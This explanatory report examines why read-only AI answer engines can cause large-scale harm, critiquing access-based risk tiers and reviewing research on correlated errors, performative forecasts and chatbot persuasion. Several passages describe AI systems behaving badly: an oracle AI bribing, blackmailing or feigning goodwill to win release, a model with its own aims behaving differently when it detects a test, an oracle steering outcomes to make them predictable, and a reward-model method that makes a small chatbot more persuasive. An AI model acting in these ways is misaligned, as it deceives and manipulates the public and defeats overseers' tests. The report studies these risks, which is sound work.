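# Why read-only AI systems can still be high-stakes: influence at scale and how to rank its risk

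## What does "read-only" mean, and why do risk tiers put such systems near the bottom?

A read-only AI system can retrieve information and give answers, but it cannot change anything outside the conversation, such as by editing data, sending messages, spending money or operating other systems. Permission to make such changes is called write access. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of an assistant that searches people's calendars and suggests a time to meet. That assistant is read-only, but it would need write access to book the meeting and send the invitations.

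Organisations that deploy AI often sort their systems into risk tiers, which determine how much checking each system gets. Many schemes assign the tier mainly by a system's tools, permissions and autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person's approval. These access-based tiers tend to put read-only systems at or near the bottom. That seems right for a program that looks up stock levels in a warehouse, but less obviously right for an answer engine, which responds to a query with a written answer instead of, or above, a list of links. Hundreds of millions of people may act on its answers, and some of those answers will be wrong. Harm that results from people believing or acting on what a system told them is informational harm.

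The terms "threat model" and "deployment threshold" also come up throughout the subject. A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, and by what steps. A bank might train its tellers to check signatures because it worries about forged cheques, or buy a better vault because it worries about burglars. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists help with building biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research among the common threat models at major AI developers. A deployment threshold is a condition that, once met, requires added safeguards or review before an organisation releases a system or extends it to more users. A hospital might let ten doctors try a new assistant but require a clinical review before patients can use it.

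Few of the big public assistants are still purely read-only. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can act across a user's apps and files. The desktop app offers it alongside ordinary chat on every plan, including the free one. But someone who asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe together still gets only an answer, and that answer can be wrong whatever tools the product has. Assessing read-only risk therefore means assessing the answering function, which a product keeps when it gains tools.

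### How existing schemes rank access

AWS sorts systems into four scopes. The lowest, "No Agency", covers read-only systems that a person starts and that follow a fixed path. The highest, which AWS says brings the most risk, covers systems that start their own work and run with minimal oversight.

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, Huang (2025) objected that this single scale mixes what a system can do to data with how independently it works. Huang put the two on separate axes of a grid and multiplied their scores.

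| | Low autonomy (1) | Medium autonomy (2) | High autonomy (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A read-only system can therefore score at most 3 out of 9, however many people use it. Huang's example is a fraud-detection agent that analyses millions of transactions a day on its own initiative and flags suspicious ones for human review. Huang calls it "inherently lower risk" than an agent that can write but needs a person's approval, because it cannot block a payment or alter an account. The formula ranks them the other way, however, giving the fraud detector 3 and the supervised writer 2. The main risks Huang lists for read-only agents all involve information getting out, such as leaked records, privacy violations and the mapping of an organisation's databases. The list omits missed fraud and false alarms,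 although Huang includes the business impact of an agent's errors among the factors to weigh when choosing a scope.

Leaks are a real danger, and *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) treats them as the primary risk of read access. But they are a separate security problem that would exist even if every answer were true.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) scores a system by multiplying its criticality, autonomy, permissions and impact radius. A low-risk content helper scores 1, and an agent that can change access policies in a live system scores 48. This scheme is broader than Huang's grid because criticality includes what breaks if the service is "incorrect", so a wrong answer can raise the score. But the impact radius still depends on access, since it is the worst plausible harm given the autonomy and permissions that the organisation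 granted.

Researchers who need to grade many tools use cruder versions of the same idea. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sorts tools by keyword and puts 920 of its 968 tools in the low tier because they only search, look up or retrieve. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a read-only tool on internal data a weight of 0.5 and an irreversible write tool, such as one that executes trades, a weight of 5.0.

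Other schemes consider more than access. *Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guide for its own community, defines three risk levels based partly on an AI's influence on decisions and its external exposure. The low level covers systems for internal information that handle low-risk data and can only search, retrieve, summarise and cite. These systems do not affect legal or compliance outcomes and are not exposed to outsiders. Being read-only is therefore not enough to place a public chatbot at the low level. The guide lists customer service chatbots as moderate risk and medical diagnosis aids as high risk, in both cases only where the system involves the university's administrative data, high-risk data or health records.

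Stanford also classifies every system by its audience. For agents that deal with outsiders, such as an admissions chatbot, the guide lists the primary risk as "Reputational, legal, and regulatory exposure" and warns that hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) "become a liability". The required safeguards include telling people they are dealing with an AI and filtering its output. ChatGPT and Claude are in a separate category for assistants used by individual members of the university, where the primary risk is that someone will paste Stanford's data into them.

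*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, one of two relevant frameworks from Singapore. It was developed by GovTech, the government's technology agency. An organisation lists what its system can do, looks up the matching risks in a register, and rates each one from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues hold that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier", but their register also includes informational harm. They apply the framework to an imaginary "Researcher", which searches the web and writes a report on whatever the user asks. Made-up facts and unreliable websites each rate 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Unqualified medical, financial or legal advice rates 4 for both, partly because users "are likely to trust the outputs". All three risks meet the imaginary company's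 thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it must adopt controls for them.

The framework judges impact by the domain, the use case, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is, but not by the size of the audience. In one entry, on users steering the Researcher to unintended purposes, Khoo and colleagues limit the impact score to 2 because the output is "consumed by the user only". That is fair for one user, but it does not address the case where a very large number of users each consume an output with the same mistake.

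The other framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Its table of risk factors starts with the domain and how much error it can tolerate, then covers data, external systems, the scope of the agent's actions and whether anyone can reverse them. On scope, it notes that an agent that can only read from a database "cannot impact the database". This is true, but it doesn't address how the agent's answer may affect the person who reads it.

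Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the questions its own security team asks. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for chief information security officers, lists four:

- What untrusted content does the agent take in?
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- What is the blast radius, meaning how far would the damage spread and how bad would it be?
- Can the organisation see what the agent is doing?

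Under the second question, Clinton writes that "Read-only is a different concern from read/write", but doesn't call either one safe. Under the third, Clinton describes the scope of the damage as "one file or the whole org". This range deliberately leaves out people outside the organisation, since Clinton says the guide deals with internal risks.

### One assistant, scored

Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has the most detailed scoring table of these schemes. (It is separate from the Singapore framework with the same initials.) An assessor scores a system 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. One dimension is action authority, and its lowest level is "Read-only or advisory". Blast radius is a separate dimension, where a single user or small scope scores 1, a team or department scores 2, and anything "Enterprise-wide or public-facing" scores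 3. A system must score 1 on every dimension to be in Tier 1, the lowest tier. A single 2 or an average of 1.5 or more raises it to Tier 2, and a single 3 or full autonomy raises it to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that low scores elsewhere cannot offset one serious risk.

Their own example of a read-only system is the knowledge assistant, a type that includes both chatbots over a company's internal documents and customer-facing bots that answer common questions. They score it 2 on persistence, because it remembers the current session, and 2 on data sensitivity, because it may read internal documents. It scores 1 on the other ten dimensions:

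(10 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 14, and 14 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.17

The assistant's average score is low, but its two scores of 2 put it in Tier 2. Its total of 14 is tied with that of a code autocomplete tool as the lowest among the seven types of system that Liu and colleagues compare.

One of those ten 1s is for blast radius, which fits the internal chatbot, but under the table's wording the customer-facing bot should get a 3. Correcting that score raises the total to 16 and the average to 1.33, which moves the system to Tier 3, where the controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and sometimes board approval. So an assessor who copies the worked example will leave a public answer engine near the bottom, even though following the TrustX table to the letter would place it higher. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a primary limitation of the framework, and their example of a transaction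 agent illustrates the problem. The agent gets a 1 for action authority, the read-only score, although it carries out purchases and payments.

The dimensions also don't measure how often a system is wrong or how heavily people rely on it. Decision support systems, such as tools that advise doctors on the next step in treatment, reach Tier 3 in the comparison because some of them handle regulated data. The chance that a doctor follows bad advice doesn't directly affect the score.

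### The case for ranking by access

Permissions have a great practical advantage because people can check them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades an agent's permitted actions into twelve classes, starting with reading, and notes that this scale maps onto the identity and permission systems banks already run. An examiner can look at the access settings and the record of which tools the agent used. It is much harder to establish whether customers believed a wrong answer and what they did next.

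Permissions are also easy to enforce. If a company fears that an agent will delete its production database, Clinton advises removing the delete command, since the agent cannot use a tool it does not have. Such limits can hold even when a model is more capable than expected. Anthropic had an agent for security incidents that could read system logs, post in the messaging app Slack and draft a document. In November 2025 the company gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault and, before any human had arrived, asked a second agent that could write code for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live because the permissions still required it. Clinton sees this as a reason to limit access rather than rely on a guess about what the model can do. But the first agent, which had no access to the code, still got it changed by sending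 a message.

Read-only systems also rank lower because their mistakes are easier to reverse. A company may never recover a mistaken wire transfer or a deleted database, while a person who gets a wrong answer can still ignore it. *Agent Reliability Profiles* concludes that, on the action scale alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But the paper adds a separate adjustment for data, which can raise a read-only system's risk "materially". IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, applied the principle by scoring its IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, went to an agent with no engineer involved. For the middle 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent may diagnose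 the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act.

Access-based tiers also let reviewers focus where their attention is most useful. In *Beyond the Black Box*, 920 of 968 tools only read. If that sample is typical, sending every read-only tool for full review would leave reviewers less time for the few tools that can move money. *Recursive Governance* similarly argues that a read-only indexer should not reach the top tier merely because it has dozens of connections.

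Perhaps the most important argument for a low tier is that a person can doubt an answer, check it elsewhere or do nothing before it has any consequences. Khoo and colleagues rate poor alignment in their Researcher at only 2 for impact because a human views and verifies what it produces. How much this protects people depends on whether they actually verify the output. IMDA warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, has become a bigger concern as agents grow more capable. Its warning is about employees whose job is to approve an agent's actions, whereas a member of the public who asks a question at home has no such job and usually no training for it.

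### Whose losses the schemes count

Nearly all of these schemes are for an organisation that wants to protect its own systems, data and legal position. The TrustX framework covers "internally created" systems, according to its full title. Khoo and colleagues write for central governance teams inside organisations, and Clinton writes for security chiefs. Ranking by access makes sense for that purpose, because an intruder or a faulty agent can do the most damage where it has the most permissions. Harm to people outside the organisation who act on a wrong answer counts mainly as a legal or reputational risk to the organisation, if at all.

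The schemes that account for a public audience record only whether a system has one, regardless of its size. Stanford puts everything that faces outsiders in one category, and the TrustX scale for blast radius has no level above "public-facing". A museum chatbot with two hundred visitors a day and an answer engine with hundreds of millions of users both get a 3 on that scale.

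## How can a system that only gives answers cause large-scale harm?

A read-only system can cause harm when people act on its answers. A person believes an answer and makes a decision based on it, and someone with the necessary access then carries out that decision. A museum chatbot that gives the wrong closing time makes a few visitors waste a trip, but an answer engine that wrongly describes two medicines as safe together could put some of its users in hospital.

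The user's access is often something ordinary, such as a key to the medicine cabinet, but it can also be the kind that risk tiers measure. Suppose an engineer asks a read-only assistant how to free up space on a server and pastes in the command it suggests. If the command deletes the customer database, the harm to the company is the same as if the assistant had used its own delete permission. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of possible routes from AI to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that a read-only system's outputs may also pass to other systems with broader permissions.

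Many people who read a system's answer never act on it, which is the main argument for giving read-only systems a low risk tier. Answers can cause large-scale harm only if a great many people read them, or if the few who act on them are people whose decisions matter a great deal.

### Four origins of a harmful answer

The simplest cause of such harm is unintentional error, as when the model makes something up, misreads a source or relies on an outdated page. The operator usually benefits from fixing these errors.

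Outsiders can also cause false answers by source poisoning, which means placing content on the web so that AI systems retrieve and repeat it. The system may summarise the planted page accurately and still give a false answer. Unlike with accidental errors, someone has chosen which questions to target, so the false answers tend to appear where they benefit that person most. A seller of fake cures, for example, will target the searches that desperate patients make.

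A third possibility is that the operator steers the answers. A company could train its assistant to favour its own products, or a government could press for an official account of a war. Every user might get the same bias, but in each answer it could be too slight for any one of them to notice. The operator is best placed to see the overall pattern, but it is also causing it.

Finally, a model might have aims of its own and choose answers for the effects they will have. This is the most speculative of the four pathways. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that it would require only an objective that differs from what people intended, not consciousness or hostility. But they also say that anyone who proposes such a pathway needs evidence, or explicit assumptions, about both the model's behaviour and the setting it operates in.

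The origin of the problem affects which tests would find it. A random sample of answers gives a fair estimate of the rate of honest errors, but it could easily miss a planted claim that comes up for one unusual question. Checking for steering by the operator calls for an auditor the operator doesn't control. A model with its own aims might answer differently when it detects a test, so even a large sample could be misleading.

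### A simple model of expected harm

A rough estimate multiplies four factors:

expected harm = reach × exposure × change in behaviour per exposure × harm per changed act

Reach is the number of people who use a service in a given period. Exposure is the share of those people who receive the content, and how often they receive it. The change in behaviour is an effect size, measured here in percentage points. If 30% of people would take some action without seeing the answer and 32% take it after seeing it, the effect is 2 points. The last factor is the average damage from each extra act.

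The table uses invented figures to show how the factors combine.

| Case | Reach | Exposure | Change in behaviour | Changed acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum chatbot, wrong closing time | 6,000 | 1 in 10 | 50 points | 300 wasted trips |
| Answer engine, wrong advice on two medicines | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20 points | 2,000 risky doses |
| Answer engine, slight political slant | 100 million | 1 in 10 | 0.1 points | 10,000 votes |
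| The same slant on an obscure question | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 points | 1 vote |

The slant in the third row moves only one exposed person in a thousand, but it changes 10,000 votes because ten million people see it. In the last row, the reach and the effect are the same, but hardly anyone asks the question, so the total falls to a single vote. A small effect therefore matters only when the other factors are large, and a big user count isn't enough to estimate the harm. Companies often publish their reach, but exposure is harder to learn because it depends on logs that the operator holds.

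The change in behaviour has to be measured against what would have happened without the AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives to someone attempting dangerous scientific work. They say a fair test compares people using AI with similar people using conventional sources. The same applies to false beliefs. If a person would have read the same false claim on the first web page in a list of links, the answer engine has changed nothing. Experiments mostly measure beliefs rather than behaviour. One conversation typically shifts opinion by a few percentage points, and some of that shift disappears before anyone acts.

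For the same reason, the formula gives gross harm, without subtracting the harm the system prevents. If an answer engine that is wrong 1% of the time replaces advice from friends that is wrong 5% of the time, fewer people are misled, even though the engine's own errors still do damage. People deciding whether to release a system need the net figure, but those deciding how to make it safer can start with the gross one.

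Multiplying averages can also misstate the harm when the factors are correlated. The product overstates the harm if people check answers more carefully when the stakes are high, and understates it if the people who rely most on a chatbot are those who can't afford a doctor. The remedy is to calculate the product for each group and add the results.

The harm from each act may also depend on how many other people act the same way. One depositor who withdraws their savings does no damage to a bank, but fifty thousand who do so on the same morning may make it fail. The harm from a system's errors therefore also depends on whether they occur one at a time or all together.

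### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Suppose a million people ask the same question. In one world, each asks a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of people misled is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from that average, is

√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5

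The number misled will therefore almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300.

In another world, all million people consult one system, which gives everyone the same answer and has a 1% chance of being wrong. The average is still 10,000. But now there are only two possible results, nobody misled or everybody misled, and the standard deviation is

1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99,500

A system that only gives answers can cause large-scale harm through correlated error. For example, nothing might happen in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case a million people make the same mistake at once.

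Real answer engines fall somewhere between the two, since they vary their wording and may respond to each user's history. But even a small correlation matters. If the correlation between any two people's errors is just 0.01, on a scale where 0 is independence and 1 is a fully shared answer, the standard deviation is about 9,950, a hundred times the independent figure. People also ask an engine many different questions, and its mistakes on unrelated questions partly average out. If the million people were split evenly over a thousand unrelated questions, each with one shared answer, the standard deviation would be about 3,150.

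If each misled person suffers the same loss regardless of what happens to the others, expected harm is the same whether people use independent advisers or receive one shared answer. Sienicki and Sienicki note that expected losses add up whether or not they are linked, but links can change the odds of several severe losses happening at once. Interactions may also change the losses themselves. For example, suppose each misled person needs urgent treatment in the same week, and hospitals can treat 20,000 of them. With independent advisers, hospitals can virtually always treat everyone. With one shared answer, there is a 1% chance that 980,000 people go untreated, so the expected number untreated rises from about zero to 9,800.

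Shared errors also make second opinions less useful as a safeguard. With independent advisers, a misled person who checks with a friend has a 99% chance of finding that the friend got the right answer. If both asked the same system, they will agree and may feel more confident in the wrong answer. Switching to a rival product gives only limited protection, because several products may use the same underlying model or web pages. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a weakness in a shared model can affect many applications, with consequences that depend on each application's safeguards. Their argument is based on how the systems are built and doesn't establish how often today's answer engines make the same mistake.

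### The debate over "oracle" AI

The idea that a system could be dangerous through its answers alone predates today's chatbots. AI theorists used the word "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, and some proposed building advanced AI this way because it seemed safer than letting it act. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an oracle and found that even this narrow approach raised "considerable challenges". They worried that an oracle far more capable than its keepers might use bribery, blackmail or feigned goodwill to persuade them to give it more power, or might give answers whose indirect effects led to its release.

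Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range goals on their own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a summary for an online reading group, Bostrom thought a genie seemed more dangerous than an oracle. People who want to contain a machine tightly may do better to ask it for blueprints than for actions. But Bostrom also held that each type could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle that supplies a blueprint achieves what a genie would, as long as someone builds the design. The safety ranking is also less obvious than it looks, partly because an oracle that works exactly as intended still gives great power to whoever asks the questions.

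The same summary quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replying to people who thought an oracle would need no goals. He argued that a machine must have goals to decide how to think, since finding a good answer means searching a huge space of possible ones. Today's language models are a partial counterexample, because much of their ability comes from training to predict text, with no plan for the world built in. But developers then train the models further on scores from people or automated graders, which still pushes them somewhat towards whatever answers score well.

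The early debate mostly imagined a few cautious keepers questioning a superintelligence. Public answer engines are less capable, but far more people use them, and most of those people aren't on their guard. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, comes closer to this situation because its scenario doesn't require a machine with aims of its own. Kokotajlo imagined chatbots with millions of daily users, whose operators first tune them to keep people engaged and later retrain them to promote an ideology or a government.

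Kokotajlo labelled the post as speculation and didn't expect AI propaganda to drive the world mad. Kokotajlo forecast gradual progress in persuasion, improving defences and a moderate decline in society's ability to reason together, and put only a 5% probability on the problem being more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The case for concern rests on small gains, such as a tool that makes a group's ideas spread 10% better. If that advantage applies at every round of sharing, then after ten rounds the audience is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times what it would have been. This calculation assumes that nobody pushes back and that the audience never runs out. Kokotajlo also doubted that better tools on all sides would help the truth win, but based this mainly on an impression that public reasoning had worsened during the internet era.

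### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some answers change the facts they describe. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a lender's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

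A forecast can cause a bank run in a similar way. Banks lend out most of the money that people deposit, so even a sound bank can fail if too many depositors want their cash at once. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month if nobody expects trouble, and each percentage point of risk forecast by a trusted answer engine frightens enough depositors to add 0.9 points to the real risk. If the engine forecasts 2%, the real risk becomes 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8%. If it updates its forecast to 3.8%, the real risk rises to about 5.4%. With further updates, the forecast and the real risk both approach 20%, because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. The forecast is then accurate, but the bank is ten times as likely to fail as it would be if nobody expected trouble.

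At such a resting point, which Perdomo and colleagues call "performatively stable," the model fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, including that outcomes don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. In the bank example, a response of 0.5 points instead of 0.9 would bring the process to rest at 4%, while a response of 1 point or more would push it to certain failure.

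A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers another way. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible for this reason. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that this was too pessimistic, because a forecaster with reasonable amounts of data and computing can always find predictions that match the outcomes they help to cause. Yet these predictions may be undesirable, and by their own measure of accuracy they can score as badly as any others available. Comparing past forecasts with outcomes is a weak safety test because a forecaster that causes the outcomes can pass it.

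*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. In the bank example, a common score would be the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16. A forecast of zero leaves the real risk at 2% and has an expected score of 0.02, so the oracle has an incentive to give a calming forecast that is slightly false. But if the bank starts with a 10% risk, the oracle gets the best score by forecasting certain failure, because that forecast makes failure certain and scores zero. The oracle has an incentive to bring about whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not it is good for anyone.

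This incentive arises only if the system's score depends on events that its answers can affect. A model trained to predict a fixed collection of old text can't improve its score by changing the future. A model is closer to the dangerous case if its developers keep retraining it on how its public forecasts turned out.

Bank runs can now move very fast. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank within 24 hours in 2023, according to The Star's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). The article covers a study in which the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed British bank customers samples of AI-generated content. A third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money, and another 27% said "somewhat likely". These are only statements of intent, which take no effort to make. In terms of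 the model above, the survey set exposure at 100%, because everyone who answered had seen the content, and asked people to guess their own change in behaviour. *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classed the scenario as a hazard because no AI-driven run had happened.

Some evidence also suggests that language models wouldn't all push in the same direction. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, describes simulations of financial decisions by two kinds of AI. Simple algorithms that learn from rewards coordinated closely and were prone to extreme behaviour resembling bank runs. Language models were less prone to it, but their choices were varied and hard to predict. Such variety would make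 errors less correlated. However, the AI systems in the experiment made the decisions themselves, and thousands of people reading one published forecast could still all react in the same way.

### Does a free choice break the chain?

One might object that responsibility lies with the person who reads an answer, thinks about it and freely decides to act, not with the system. Newspapers and encyclopedias also reach millions, and few people would want a regulator to license them based on how persuasive they are.

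The objection is stronger as a point about blame and the downsides of protecting adults from opinions than as a point about risk, where it's much weaker. Drivers who follow a road map that leaves out a cliff choose where to steer, but a map that showed the cliff would still save lives. The model already includes people's freedom to ignore an answer, which lowers the change in behaviour per exposure. That factor falls to zero only if everyone ignores the answer.

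Being free to ignore an answer protects people when they can tell that it is wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who review an AI's work control it only if they have good enough information, enough time to weigh it, and the power to change what happens. Someone at home with two boxes of pills has that power, because they can decide not to take the pills. But they may well lack the information, and if they are in pain they may feel short of time.

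How easily people can check an answer depends on the question. They discover a wrong phone number when they first call it, and a faulty line of code often fails when it runs. Advice about a supplement may take years to prove wrong, and even then the person can't be sure what caused the illness. Someone wrongly told that a wild mushroom is safe may learn of the error only after eating it and getting sick. Links to sources help in principle, but few people click them, and a link to a page where someone planted the false claim will only appear to confirm it.

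A few users who check an answer can protect many who don't. Suppose a million people will receive the same wrong answer one after another, and one user in 10,000 checks it and reports the mistake. On average, the first report comes after about 10,000 people have seen the answer. If the operator corrects it immediately, the other 99% never receive it. A shared error is better than a million separate ones in this respect, because a single fix works for everyone who asks later. People who have already asked are harder to help. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, but a chatbot's answer is in a private conversation that the user may never reopen.

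The protection weakens when the answers differ. If the same million people receive a thousand different false answers, each seen by a thousand people, about 90% of those answers will never reach anyone who checks them. Someone who plants content can exploit this by choosing questions that few people ask, and an operator who is steering the answers can ignore the reports.

Checking the forecast may not help at all in a bank run. A depositor might read the accounts, correctly conclude that the bank was sound when the forecast appeared, and still withdraw everything, because other depositors have seen the forecast too and the last in the queue may get nothing.

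## How much can a single conversation with an AI change what people believe and do?

In experiments, about ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade typically moves people's opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, although most of the shift fades within months. Such conversations can also lead people to sign petitions, give money to charity and choose different products. These results help estimate the change in behaviour per exposure, one of the four factors in the model of expected harm. Access-based tiers would rank these chatbots as low-risk, because they could only talk or, in one study, search a catalogue of books.

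### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the experiments follow the same steps. Participants read a political statement and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to either a chatbot that argues for the statement or a neutral chat on an unrelated subject, and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If both groups start at 40, and the persuasive group finishes at 52 and the neutral group at 42, the effect is 10 points rather than 12, because ratings rose by 2 points even without the persuasion.

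The first rating makes the estimate more precise because people's opinions before a chat are a good predictor of their opinions after it. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first one reduces the standard error to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its original size. Without the first rating, researchers would need 1 ÷ 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many participants to get the same precision.

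An average effect of 10 points on a rating scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a tenth of the group moved by 100, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Studies that count how many people support a policy or sign a petition are more useful for estimating harm.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this kind. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among people who disagreed at the start.

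Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that interaction added much to a single generic message, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample and saw the same advantage for conversation with a second model.

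They also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive. Some involve post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of text.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 points |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 points |
| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
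| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 points |

Post-training made models as much as 51% more persuasive, and the best prompt made them 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade. Personalisation mattered much less. No method added more than a point, even though the models received people's initial opinions and the reasons behind them, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. This suggests that a chatbot doesn't need a detailed profile of its user to be persuasive, so limits on personal data would do little to prevent this kind of influence.

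The third row of the table describes a method that people with modest resources could copy. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, a "reward model", to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted several replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the reward model made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Safeguards at the big AI companies therefore can't fully control who has a persuasive chatbot. But someone who builds one still has to find people to talk to it, whereas a popular answer engine already has an audience.

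### Chatbots against campaign adverts

An effect of 10 points can be compared with the effects of ordinary political campaigning. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025, *Nature*) tested chatbot conversations with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed voters' preferences several times more than typical political adverts do, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. The comparison is only rough because the figures for adverts came from earlier experiments with different participants.

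Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to a chatbot, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or an unrelated video. The political video argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state tuition at state colleges. It raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. They planned the same test for a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault turned the video into a blank page, so they used an adjusted result from an earlier study, which put the video at 5.9 points against 13.6 for the chatbots.

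The chatbots also had more time to persuade people, since a typical conversation contained over 600 words from the chatbot, which take longer to read than a one-minute advert takes to watch. The results show that people who finish a conversation are more likely to change their minds than those who watch one advert, but they don't show which is more effective per minute of attention.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment to compare four newer models. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on one of the two issues. It was given either a plain instruction to persuade or the prompt about facts and evidence that had worked best in the *Science* study. The table shows how much the share of people supporting the policy changed, in percentage points.

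| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Facts prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude had the largest average effect and Grok the smallest, as in the first experiment. But the ranking depends on the prompt. GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the facts prompt, so a safety test that used only one prompt could seriously underestimate a model's effect.

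### Chatbots against expert humans

Tadepalli describes a 2025 review that pooled seven early studies and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Newer models have been more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people talked to either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

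| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

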